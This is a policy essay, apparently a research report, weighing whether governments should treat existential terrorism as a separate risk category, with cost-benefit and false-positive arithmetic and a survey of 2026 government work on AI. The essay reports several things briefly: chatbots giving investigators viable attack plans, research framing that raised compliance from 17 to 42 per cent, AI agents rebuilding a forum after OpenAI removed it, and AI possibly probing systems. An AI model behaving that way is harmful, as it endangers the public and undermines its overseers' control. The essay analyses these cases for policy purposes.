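| Distinct cause | Partly, since states could also attack | Yes, because the attack is separate from the danger | No, because other shocks provoke similar reactions |
| Distinct remedies | Some, mainly investigating people | Yes, protecting or duplicating critical measures | Few, beyond restraint by governments |
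| Responsible body | Counterterrorism agencies | None with a clear duty | None |
| Evidence of its own | A few failed plots | Attacks on lesser safeguards | Reactions to past attacks, with disputed effects |

Most rich countries already have a body responsible for dealing with existential attacks, but it works mostly on other threats. In Britain, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets a national threat level, which it raised from "substantial" to "severe" on 30 April 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026) attributes this to a rising threat from individuals and small groups, and to a stabbing in north London. The level describes how likely an attack is, whatever its size, so a series of knife attacks could raise it while a slow, secret plan to make a pathogen left it unchanged.

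Official language is also too imprecise for this subject. The *Annual Terrorism Threat Report 2025* (2026) from Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer, says there is only a "remote chance" that any terrorist could now carry out a highly sophisticated CBRN attack. British intelligence uses that phrase for any probability from zero to 5 per cent. That is reassuring about next year, but the range is too wide to show whether the threat justifies a small office or no resources at all.

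Governments can produce some evidence without waiting for an attack. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires insurers to estimate what they would lose in attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) suggests extending this method to advanced AI. One team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each.

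The Atlanta exercise asked insurers only about costs, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover. They have no comparable basis for estimating how likely anyone is to build the bomb, and even less for estimating the chance of an existential attack. But Carpenter and colleagues also expect detail to expose implausible stories, and they have a point. For example, checking the numbers in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's asteroid scenario would have shown that the mission was going to fail even without the truck bomb.

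Spoilers have the best claim to a separate category, but there is little reason to call it terrorism, because a hostile state, an angry employee or a hurricane could also stop a rocket launch. Current policy has no list of the protective measures that humanity could not do without, and no one whose job is to ask how each might fail.

Systemic harm offers the weakest case for a separate terrorism category. The main remedy is for governments to react sensibly, and a counterterrorism agency would be poorly placed to warn ministers against spending too much on counterterrorism. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves expect prevention here to "look much like normal counterterrorism".

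### Agents, adaptation and warning

The most general argument for sorting by actor is Torres's point that a technology threatens nobody without an agent to use it. Torres compares two imaginary worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, but they are peaceful and compassionate. World Y has only one, but its inhabitants are warlike. Y is more likely to destroy itself, even though someone who counted only technologies would think X more dangerous.

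World X may not be so safe, because if it has 1,000 such technologies, each with a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident every year, its yearly risk is about 1 per cent. World Y is then more dangerous only if the yearly chance that its inhabitants use their single weapon is higher than 1 per cent. Torres recognises the problem and thinks that far more people might cause an existential catastrophe by mistake than on purpose. Torres also counts a superintelligent AI system acting on its own goals as an agent. The argument is a good reason to study everyone who might misuse a dangerous technology, including careless scientists, but terrorists would be a small part of that study. It also doesn't apply to asteroids and volcanoes, which involve no agent.

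A more practical argument for a separate category is that adversaries, unlike accidents, adapt to precautions. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in any year. Halving the chance of an accident at one of them cuts the total risk by about a twentieth. Halving the chance that a break-in succeeds at that laboratory may achieve nothing, because the attackers can go to one of the other nine. British officials partly allow for this by assessing malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, since malicious threats can change faster. The American cycle of one report every ten years is much better suited to volcanic eruptions than to terrorism.

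Terrorists adapt, but so do hostile states, which have far greater resources. The AI agents that rebuilt their message board after OpenAI removed it did something similar. Adaptation is therefore a reason to distinguish hostile or goal-directed actors in general, not just terrorists, from accidents.

Motive can also give early warning that accidents don't, because people who want to end the world sometimes say so in advance. Aum's leader preached about a coming apocalyptic war for years before the Tokyo attack. But someone has to be responsible for noticing such signs and free to act on them, and the Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a religion. The signs are also common among people who never hurt anyone. Early warning is therefore a good reason to have a few specialists who understand apocalyptic groups, but not to expect them to predict attacks.

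The argument from spoilers is the hardest to answer because neither NASA's engineers, who study how to deflect an asteroid, nor counterterrorism officers, who watch groups that might attack people, have much reason to ask who might want the deflection to fail. Willis and colleagues list dozens of ways to reduce the six risks in their summary table, from early detection of asteroids to stockpiles of food, but none concerns protecting those measures from attack. Critics can reply that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act already brings NASA and the FBI into the same consultation. Officials could raise the matter there, but they are not required to.

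### Shared controls and small death tolls

The case against a separate category is that many controls work whatever the source of the threat. A vaccine protects people whether a virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist. In RAND's summary table, a single entry on preventing pandemics covers all three origins. The British government also keeps stockpiles and expert teams for consequences that many emergencies share, regardless of cause. Sorting risks by actor could mean building the same defence several times or arguing about whose budget should pay for it.

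This argument is more convincing for responding to disasters than for preventing them. Suppose a laboratory has two independent safety systems, and each fails on one day in 1,000. Both will fail by chance on the same day only once in a million days. But if one employee can switch off both, their failures are no longer independent. If there is a one in 10,000 chance on any day that such an employee tries, a double failure is about a hundred times as likely as the engineers calculated. They would have to consider hostile people to see this, but they could do so as part of ordinary laboratory safety.

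Another objection is that terrorism kills very few people. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart argued in *Hardly Existential* (2010) that politicians had greatly exaggerated the threat. They estimated that an American's yearly chance of being killed by terrorists averaged about one in 3.5 million from 1970 to 2007. Regulators commonly accept yearly risks of around one in a million from other sources.

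Mueller and Stewart also proposed a cost-benefit test. A security programme is worth its cost C if

N × L × R > C,

where N is the number of attacks a year that would succeed without it, L the loss from each, and R the share of that loss it prevents. In a 2011 article, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, they applied the test to the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States had added to domestic security since 9/11. For attacks that each cause $100 million in damage, and with R at 0.45, the spending breaks even at

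75,000,000,000 / (100,000,000 × 0.45) ≈ 1,667

attacks a year, or more than four a day. Nobody believes that so many were on their way. For attacks as costly as 9/11 the number would be far smaller, but the United States would still need to face them much more often than it has.

This is a strong case against large spending on ordinary terrorism. It is weaker against preparing for existential terrorism, because an average of past deaths can't include an event that has never happened. Measuring risk per person also treats extinction like any other cause of death. If terrorists had a one in 3.5 million chance of causing extinction each year, this would add as much to an American's annual chance of being killed as all the terrorism in Mueller and Stewart's record. The extinction risk would amount to about one in 35,000 per century. Both risks would be acceptable by the regulators' standard,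 but that standard was written for the deaths of individuals in a population that survives.

A third argument is that hazard policy can deal with terrorists adequately. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a plan for managing advanced AI as a matter of national security, and it treats terrorists as one kind of user whom AI policy must stop. Under the plan, states would deter one another from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, cooperate to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and compete in AI by safer means, such as making their own chips.

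The plan shows that policymakers can take terrorists seriously without a separate category. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still have to divide actors by type, because a threat to disable data centres may restrain a government that owns some but not a cult that owns none. Under their form of deterrence, great powers that expect one another to sabotage AI projects may also blame a rival for a terrorist attack on a data centre. Somebody working only on terrorism, or only on relations between states, could easily miss that risk.

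### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument ultimately depends on how much could be lost. Mueller and Stewart's formula shows how much the size of that loss affects the conclusion.

Suppose a government office costs $10 million a year and removes 1 per cent of the risk that terrorists will cause extinction. Value each of today's 8 billion lives at $6.5 million, roughly what American agencies used in 2010. Extinction then costs $52,000 trillion, and the office breaks even if the yearly risk is

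10,000,000 / (52,000,000,000,000,000 × 0.01) ≈ 1/52,000,000,

or one in 52 million. That is within the range that people seriously discuss.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) uses 10<sup>16</sup> future lives as a conservative estimate of what humanity could lose. If those lives are counted, the same office breaks even at a yearly risk of about one in 65 trillion. Nobody could tell such a probability from zero, and almost any imagined end of the world would meet the threshold. Under this formula, a government could justify spending $100 billion a year on 10,000 offices, each for a different far-fetched disaster.

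Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet, and simple expected value reasoning seems to require you to hand it over, however unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise. Few people think you should, but philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Some suggest ignoring very small probabilities, while others would limit how much any outcome can count.

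Officials can compare extinction risks without settling that dispute, because the stakes are the same for each. Enormous stakes therefore cannot by themselves put terrorism ahead of other extinction risks. To take invented figures, if $10 million removed 1 per cent of a one in 10 million yearly risk of extinction from terrorism, it would lower the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion. If the same money removed 0.1 per cent of a one in 100,000 yearly risk from all engineered pandemics, it would lower the chance by one in 100 million, which is ten times as much.

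The stakes also count against a policy that might backfire. If a new category had an equally tiny chance of provoking the overreaction that Kallenborn and Ackerman warn about, the expected harm would be as enormous as the expected benefit. They ask what a state might do, up to mass torture or nuclear war, if it believed humanity's survival was at risk.

The stakes are a good reason to research existential terrorism, which is most of what Kallenborn and Ackerman ask governments to do, but a poor reason to set up anything permanent before that research is done. A few months of research cost little and can hardly do harm, and researchers may find that a probability is much higher or lower than anyone thought.

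### Three options

Governments could treat existential terrorism as a separate category, with its own entry in risk assessments and its own staff. Nobody seems to have made a full case for this policy, though Kallenborn and Ackerman come closest. They want intelligence or police agencies to create a dedicated "existential terrorism awareness function", but they would accept adding the duties to existing jobs, and they expect any special unit to do other work too because cases are so rare. They don't ask governments to add terrorism to lists of global hazards. Torres proposed a new academic subfield, "agential riskology", which would cover many agents besides terrorists.

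The main advantage of a separate category is that one team could follow a group across different types of weapons. Aum pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a government that sorted only by hazard might have had three sets of experts, each studying only one of those programs. The main disadvantage is that terrorism could crowd out other hazards, as it did before Hurricane Katrina, when it dominated DHS's planning. A small awareness unit would be unlikely to distort priorities that much, but categories attract funding, especially after an attack.

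A government could instead add a hostile-actor check to every hazard plan. Planners of an asteroid mission, a vaccination campaign or a set of AI safeguards would have to ask who might want it to fail, whether one person could make it fail, and how long a replacement would take. The check would cover states and insiders as well as terrorists. Parts of it already exist. British officials score the likelihood of an attack by weighing intent, capability and vulnerability, but only for risks they already class as malicious, so their method doesn't score floods for the chance that someone will disable the flood barrier.

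Kallenborn and Ackerman recommend something similar when they urge states to judge how vulnerable and how critical each protective measure is. *Superintelligence Strategy* does much of this for AI. But nobody appears to have proposed the check for all hazards as an alternative to a separate category, or tested it against objections. One objection is that planners would treat it as a formality. It would also do nothing about systemic harm, which comes from decisions made after an attack, often by people unfamiliar with hazard plans.

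The check would at least be cheap relative to the risk. The illustrative chance of a spoiler letting a large asteroid hit the Earth was one in 20 million per century. Even if the impact killed everyone, that would average four deaths a year, or about $26 million a year at $6.5 million per death. That easily justifies a few weeks of a security expert's time whenever somebody plans a real mission, but probably not a permanent counterterrorism programme for asteroids.

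The last option is to change nothing. Mueller and Stewart seem most likely to defend it, since they think governments already spend too much on terrorism, but they were writing about ordinary attacks and did not consider spoilers. RAND's assessment leaves terrorism off its list because Congress did, so the omission is weak support for this option. The best argument for changing nothing is that ordinary counterterrorism already includes some of the monitoring Kallenborn and Ackerman want, as they admit. That argument is reasonable for existential attacks but weak for spoilers, because the police can watch every known terrorist group and still not know which rocket, laboratory or team of engineers the world most needs to protect.

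## What governments could do, and what could go wrong

Kallenborn and Ackerman ask governments for more than research, but they don't estimate what their proposals would cost. They want police or intelligence agencies to watch for groups that hope to end humanity, and states to share what they learn, even with rivals. They also want states to protect and duplicate critical measures, look for dangerous insiders and accept a moral duty to act.

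### Watching apocalyptic groups

Kallenborn and Ackerman propose monitoring terrorist groups that openly want existential harm, factions with that aim inside other terrorist groups, and apocalyptic organisations that have never used violence. Ordinary counterterrorism already covers known terrorist groups and their factions, so the proposal would mainly add monitoring of peaceful organisations.

Ten analysts at $250,000 a year each would cost $2.5 million, which is very little for a large country. In their Irregular Warfare Initiative article, Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that agencies keep most of their resources on existing threats and reserve some capacity for existential terrorism, including tracking technology that could let more people cause existential harm. Adding these duties to existing jobs would be cheaper, but managers would then have to recognise when scattered evidence pointed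 to a threat, which is hard when nobody works on it full time.

The analysts would be useful even if nobody ever tried to end humanity, because a sect like Aum can kill many people without coming close to causing human extinction.

### Fifty false alarms

The difficulty is that almost every apocalyptic group is harmless. Suppose a country has 1,000 such groups and one is dangerous. Analysts have a screen that catches 90 per cent of dangerous groups and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. On average it flags 0.9 dangerous groups and about 50 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged group is dangerous is

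0.9 / (0.9 + 50) ≈ 1.8%.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Harmless groups flagged | Chance that a flagged group is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1.8% |
| The screen catches every dangerous group | 50 | 2.0% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of harmless groups | 10 | 8.3% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless groups | 1 | 47% |
| Flagged groups must also fail a second, independent screen of the same quality | 2.5 | 24% |
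| There are 10,000 groups, one of them dangerous | 500 | 0.2% |

A screen that caught every dangerous group would barely help, because the problem is the harmless groups it flags. Adding a second screen helps much more, although it raises the chance of missing the dangerous group from 10 to 19 per cent. The second screen also has to use different evidence. If analysts have already read a group's sermons, reading its pamphlets amounts to repeating the same screen, whereas checking whether it has tried to buy pathogens or recruit microbiologists would give them new information.

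Nobody could know that a screen was as accurate as the ones in these examples. Analysts would need a sample of dangerous groups to measure what share it catches, and there have been perhaps two, Aum and RISE, neither of which quite wanted extinction. Even if a screen would have caught both, its true success rate could be as low as 16 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

A 1.8 per cent chance is still about 18 times the average for all 1,000 groups. That seems enough to justify spending two weeks reading what each flagged group has published, which would take about two analyst-years in total, but it would not justify a raid. Following all the flagged groups around the clock, at 20 officers each, would take about 1,000 officers, and nearly all of them would be watching innocent people.

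### Belief and violence

Apocalyptic belief is part of ordinary religion. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39 per cent of American adults said that humanity was living in the end times. International human rights law protects holding any belief, without exception, and allows limits only on how people express it or act on it. In the United States, the government cannot punish people for advocating violence unless they intend to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Under that rule, a preacher who tells a congregation that God will soon want everybody dead has probably committed no crime.

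Kallenborn and Ackerman acknowledge that monitoring peaceful groups would be difficult to reconcile with freedom of religion and speech, but they don't explain how to reconcile them. Reading public material is fairly easy to defend, but using informers or intercepting messages is much harder to defend when the only ground for suspicion is doctrine. Software could make this worse. Privacy International, a British campaign group, told a meeting held alongside the UN Human Rights Council that counterterrorism risk models can turn ordinary people into suspects without solid grounds, and that biased data leads to discrimination.

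The police response to a suspected threat can matter as much as detecting it. In 1985 the FBI surrounded the Arkansas compound of the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, an apocalyptic far-right group. Negotiators persuaded its members to surrender without a shot, and agents found cyanide that the group had meant for city water supplies. In 1993 federal agents raided the Branch Davidians, an apocalyptic sect near Waco, Texas, that they suspected of having illegal weapons. The raid killed ten people, and 76 more died when the compound burned down at the end of a 51-day siege. Two years later Timothy McVeigh, partly in revenge for Waco, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. A heavy-handed response can also seem to confirm a sect's prophecy that the authorities will come to destroy it.

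### Warning a rival

American intelligence agencies already have a general duty to warn people, including foreigners, when they learn of a plan to kill them, and they have applied it to rival countries. In December 2017 Vladimir Putin thanked Donald Trump for a CIA tip that had helped Russia stop an attack in St Petersburg. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia about a coming attack near Moscow. Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall there.

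Kallenborn and Ackerman go further and think states should also give one another money and technology to counter existential terrorists. They expect that adversaries would in practice share only intelligence about specific threats. Sending a warning costs almost no money, but it may reveal how a government obtained the information. A rival's weapons scientists might also learn something new from a warning about an engineered pathogen.

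A rival may also disagree about who is dangerous. In 2017 Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses as extremists, and the authorities have since imprisoned many of them. The Witnesses expect the present world to end soon, but they refuse on principle to take up arms. A shared list of apocalyptic groups could help a government persecute people like them, so sharing details of a plot would be much safer than sharing membership lists.

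A working communication channel between rivals would still help after an accident or a false alarm, even if no terrorist ever appears. One such channel is under discussion for AI. Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* reports a September 2026 proposal for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI safety problems that could threaten national security.

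### Spare rockets and trusted staff

Of the proposals, the case for duplicating critical measures depends least on terrorism. Suppose an ordinary fault would ruin one asteroid mission in 20, and a saboteur would ruin one in 1,000. With a second, fully independent mission, the chance that faults ruin both is one in 400, and the chance that saboteurs do is one in a million. About 98 per cent of the improvement comes from protection against ordinary faults. Kallenborn and Ackerman likewise note, without giving figures, that missing parts, natural hazards and human error could all stop a mission.

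A second mission might cost several hundred million dollars, judging by the price of DART, but a government would have to pay for it only if an asteroid were coming. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that the United States encourage its allies to run deflection tests. China is not an ally, but it has announced plans for a test. Its rockets would be a useful backup because attackers at an American launch site could not reach them.

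Another recommendation is to build more seed banks, and seeds from one bank have already been used to restore another's collection. During the Syrian war, scientists lost access to an international collection of crop seeds near Aleppo. They had stored duplicates in the Svalbard vault in the Norwegian Arctic, and from 2015 they used these to rebuild the collection in Lebanon and Morocco.

Secrecy is a more doubtful form of protection. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest classifying critical details of future planetary defence missions, although they want NASA as a whole to stay open. That would make an attack harder to plan, which helps only if someone wants to carry one out. Whether or not anyone does, outside scientists could no longer check the calculations, and people who already suspected that a mission's rocket was a weapon would have another reason to think so.

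Kallenborn and Ackerman also warn that security staff might delay a mission while responding to a threat. If the launch window lasts a few days, closing the site to search for a bomb could do as much harm as the bomb, and a hoax phone call could be enough to close it. Planners would have to decide beforehand how much danger to the launch crew they would accept.

To guard against insiders, Kallenborn and Ackerman want critical projects to look for staff who show extreme misanthropy. Background checks can miss important signs. Psychiatrists who reviewed the case of the army scientist blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters concluded that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a security clearance if officials had known of it. But a test for misanthropy, like a test for dangerous sects, would mostly flag innocent people. In a workforce of 10,000 with one saboteur, a 5 per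 cent error rate would put about 500 innocent people under suspicion. Other staff might hide depression or avoid treatment to keep their jobs.

Requiring two people to approve any critical step would usually be better than having staff judge their colleagues' opinions of humanity. It would slow the work and need more staff, but the second person would also catch honest mistakes. The rule fails only if two insiders conspire or one deceives the other.

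### A duty to act

Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that states, companies and communities all have a moral obligation to combat people who want to cause existential harm, because they threaten everyone. Governments already have a strong reason to stop attacks that would kill their own citizens, so the obligation adds most when the danger is abroad. It might, for example, require a rich country to pay for laboratory security in a poor one. That could be expensive, but it would also make laboratory accidents less likely.

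Their list of what states should do to existential terrorists includes arresting them and, "if appropriate, otherwise neutralising" them. Critics of security policy would see a danger in attaching this duty to the label "existential terrorist". Scholars call it "securitisation" when officials present something as a threat to survival so that the public accepts measures it would normally reject. The word "terrorism" often has this effect by itself, and adding "existential" makes it stronger.

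Simple expected value reasoning could justify torture even when it would almost certainly fail. If torturing a suspect had a one in a billion chance of preventing 8 billion deaths, it would save eight lives on average. By the same reasoning, officials should torture every member of the 50 harmless groups if they could not completely rule them out as a threat.

One reply is that this calculation leaves out the harm that false confessions do. Before the invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on claims by a prisoner who later said he had made them up to stop his mistreatment. The UN Convention against Torture also allows no exceptions, even in war or a public emergency, and an absolute rule is most valuable when officials are sure that their case should be an exception.

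Kallenborn and Ackerman raise the problem themselves. They add that a government might only pretend to believe humanity was in danger, and use the threat of existential terrorism as a "smokescreen" for brutality. They leave the solution to others, which is a serious gap because their paper also proposes a duty to act.

Defenders of the proposals can argue that governments already abuse such labels. Russia, for example, banned the Jehovah's Witnesses without any theory of existential terrorism. Analysts could also work under existing rules on warrants, and many precautions don't require anyone to judge beliefs. A company that checks every order for dangerous DNA treats a sect and a university alike. These are good reasons to think that governments could do most of what Kallenborn and Ackerman want without new powers, but they are also reasons not to adopt a new label.

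### Surveillance in a vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes the strongest case for new powers. Bostrom suggests that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from acting on dangerous plans, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that almost any act will appeal to somebody. If one person could destroy a city with easily available materials, ordinary policing would come too late. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to protect a vulnerable world would require far more effective preventive policing and global governance.

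Bostrom's best-known illustration is a "freedom tag", a device worn like a necklace, with cameras pointing in several directions. Software would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom says governments could watch everybody this way for about $140 a person a year, or around 1 per cent of world output.

False alarms would be a problem here too. Suppose one person in a million is dangerous, and the software flags 90 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Among 8 billion people, it would flag about 7,200 dangerous people and 8 million harmless ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 of those flagged would be dangerous. Officers could clear many people quickly by watching the recordings, but some of the harmless people would live in countries where those wrongly suspected by the police have little recourse.

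Bostrom told Cherwell, Oxford University's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and only describes what a general ability to protect civilisation would need. Critics have sometimes missed this qualification. The online essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* attacked the plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". After a reader objected, the essayist accepted that Bostrom was giving one reason for surveillance, to be weighed against others. On Bostrom's account, the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

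The qualification is fair, but it doesn't settle how the risk of tyranny compares with the risk that surveillance would remove. If there were a 10 per cent chance that unwatched individuals would destroy civilisation, and surveillance halved it, surveillance would remove five percentage points of risk. If it also brought a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, and tyranny were as bad as destruction, there would be no net benefit. Nobody can estimate the reduction or the added risk well enough to say which is larger.

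Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, identifies the same conflict. It warns that some surveillance might be necessary to stop rogue actors but could then expand or become permanent, and that measures against one of these dangers can worsen the other. Martin rated stable totalitarianism as less plausible than AI-driven war, but the report presents these ratings as first impressions.

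The argument for mass surveillance is weak for now, because probably no private individual can destroy civilisation. It would become much stronger if somebody found a way to do so. Bostrom has also discussed having a surveillance system ready but switched off. This would avoid some of the daily intrusion, but anyone who took over the government could switch it on.

### How the UN imagined AI-enabled terrorism

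Critics also object to experts constructing a threat before there is much evidence for it. Martini's *The inescapable future of AI-enabled security* examines two 2021 reports on AI and terrorism by the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre and a UN research institute on crime. The two bodies found no concrete evidence that terrorists intended to use AI, but said it was "prudent to assume" that terrorists knew about it. They also asked "whether – or perhaps better when" AI would become a terrorist tool.

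Part of the support came from a group of 27 specialists, of whom 44 per cent thought malicious use by terrorists very likely and the other 56 per cent thought it somewhat likely. The reports also scored the likelihood of three invented stories, including one in which a swarm of drones kills an activist, at between 2.8 and 3.8 out of 5. Martini argues that this scoring makes speculation look like measurement. The scores are close to the middle of the scale and give little indication of how often such events would happen.

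Martini's larger complaint is that the reports treat political choices as technical ones. They mention discrimination, privacy and mass surveillance, but mostly as challenges for authorities to overcome with better data and safeguards. An agency that sees every doubt about a tool this way will rarely decide not to use it. The reports also describe the prediction of attacks as a "Holy Grail" for security forces, though they say that algorithms that try to predict what an individual will do are of very limited value.

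The prediction appears to have come true. According to Juelich, Boko Haram has built AI into its everyday operations since 2023, two years after the reports appeared. This doesn't refute Martini, who analyses language and doesn't test forecasts, but it does show that governments would have acted late if they had waited for firm evidence. However, the evidence concerns bombs, drones and raids, so it supports better safeguards on chatbots but not predictive policing or claims about human extinction.

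Martini's criticism applies more strongly to existential terrorism than it did to AI-enabled terrorism, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Some speculation is therefore unavoidable, but officials can at least publish their assumptions, invite people outside the security services to challenge them, and set an expiry date for any special powers.

### What governments are doing in late 2026

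Government work on terrorism and AI is growing quickly, but nearly all of it concerns people who might use AI to carry out an ordinary attack. Senator Maggie Hassan, who commissioned the test in which four chatbots gave investigators largely viable attack plans, will take over the US Senate's homeland security committee in January 2027. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that one of her first hearings will be on AI risks.

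Hassan wants to bar companies from releasing an AI model until they have shown that its safeguards would stop people from using it to plan attacks, according to NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). She also wants to hold companies to a high standard for reporting people who abuse their models to the police, and wants Congress to consider new defences for power grids and other critical infrastructure, perhaps including defensive AI.

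It would be hard to show that a safeguard works. Tech Against Terrorism found that models answered 17 per cent of its requests when it asked plainly and 42 per cent when it described the same requests as research, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*. MeriTalk (2026) reported that the investigators who tested the four chatbots agreed they had run too few trials for statistical significance. A law would therefore have to specify how many tests a model must pass and who chooses the wording. Reports to the police would also cover many novelists, students and researchers.

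The national AI institutes have a narrower focus. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the American and British ones were mainly concerned with biological, chemical and cyber risks. Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test* reports the same focus in the American centre's agreements to test leading companies' models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 tells agencies to measure models' cyber abilities, but there appears to be no plan to measure systematically how models respond to would-be terrorists. The British institute also studies how people might lose control of advanced AI, which is the closest any of these bodies comes to addressing existential harm. That research concerns the danger from the AI system itself rather than from a terrorist who disables the controls.

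The United Nations has mostly held meetings and offered guidance. In February 2026 it planned to present a practice guide on using AI against violent extremism while protecting human rights, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance takes focus at UN security dialogue*. Saudi Arabia called for more cooperation and training during the UN's Counter-Terrorism Week in the summer. According to a UN transcript of another event, a speaker had asked a chatbot what was new in the field and read out its answer that AI had not yet revolutionised counterterrorism.

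AI was a major topic in leaders' speeches at the General Assembly in September. That month Alexandre Zouev, acting head of the UN's counterterrorism office, warned that terrorist groups increasingly use AI, according to 1news.az's *В ООН заявили, что террористы все чаще используют ИИ*. Speaking to mark 25 years of the Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee, he said his office was helping states build up their defences, and did not mention attacks on safeguards.

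The UN Institute for Disarmament Research went a little further in October, announcing an initiative on the misuse of AI by armed groups. Boston 25 News reports that the institute's new centre on AI has funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so the cooperation between rivals that Kallenborn and Ackerman hoped for is possible, at least in research. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, also warned that the margin for human judgement was narrowing in nuclear matters, which bears on existential harm. But he was talking about armed forces rather than armed groups, and he was vague about what the new work would involve.

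None of these plans covers who might want to disable an AI safeguard for everyone, or how quickly anyone could restore it. Hassan's proposed inquiry into recent outages at technology companies and government systems comes closest. The White House and the companies say there was no attack. Hassan told NHPR that AI might have been probing the systems for weaknesses, or that hostile people might have been testing them. If a safeguard failed, investigators would also have to determine whether the cause was an accident, AI or sabotage, but so far the inquiry covers only the outages.
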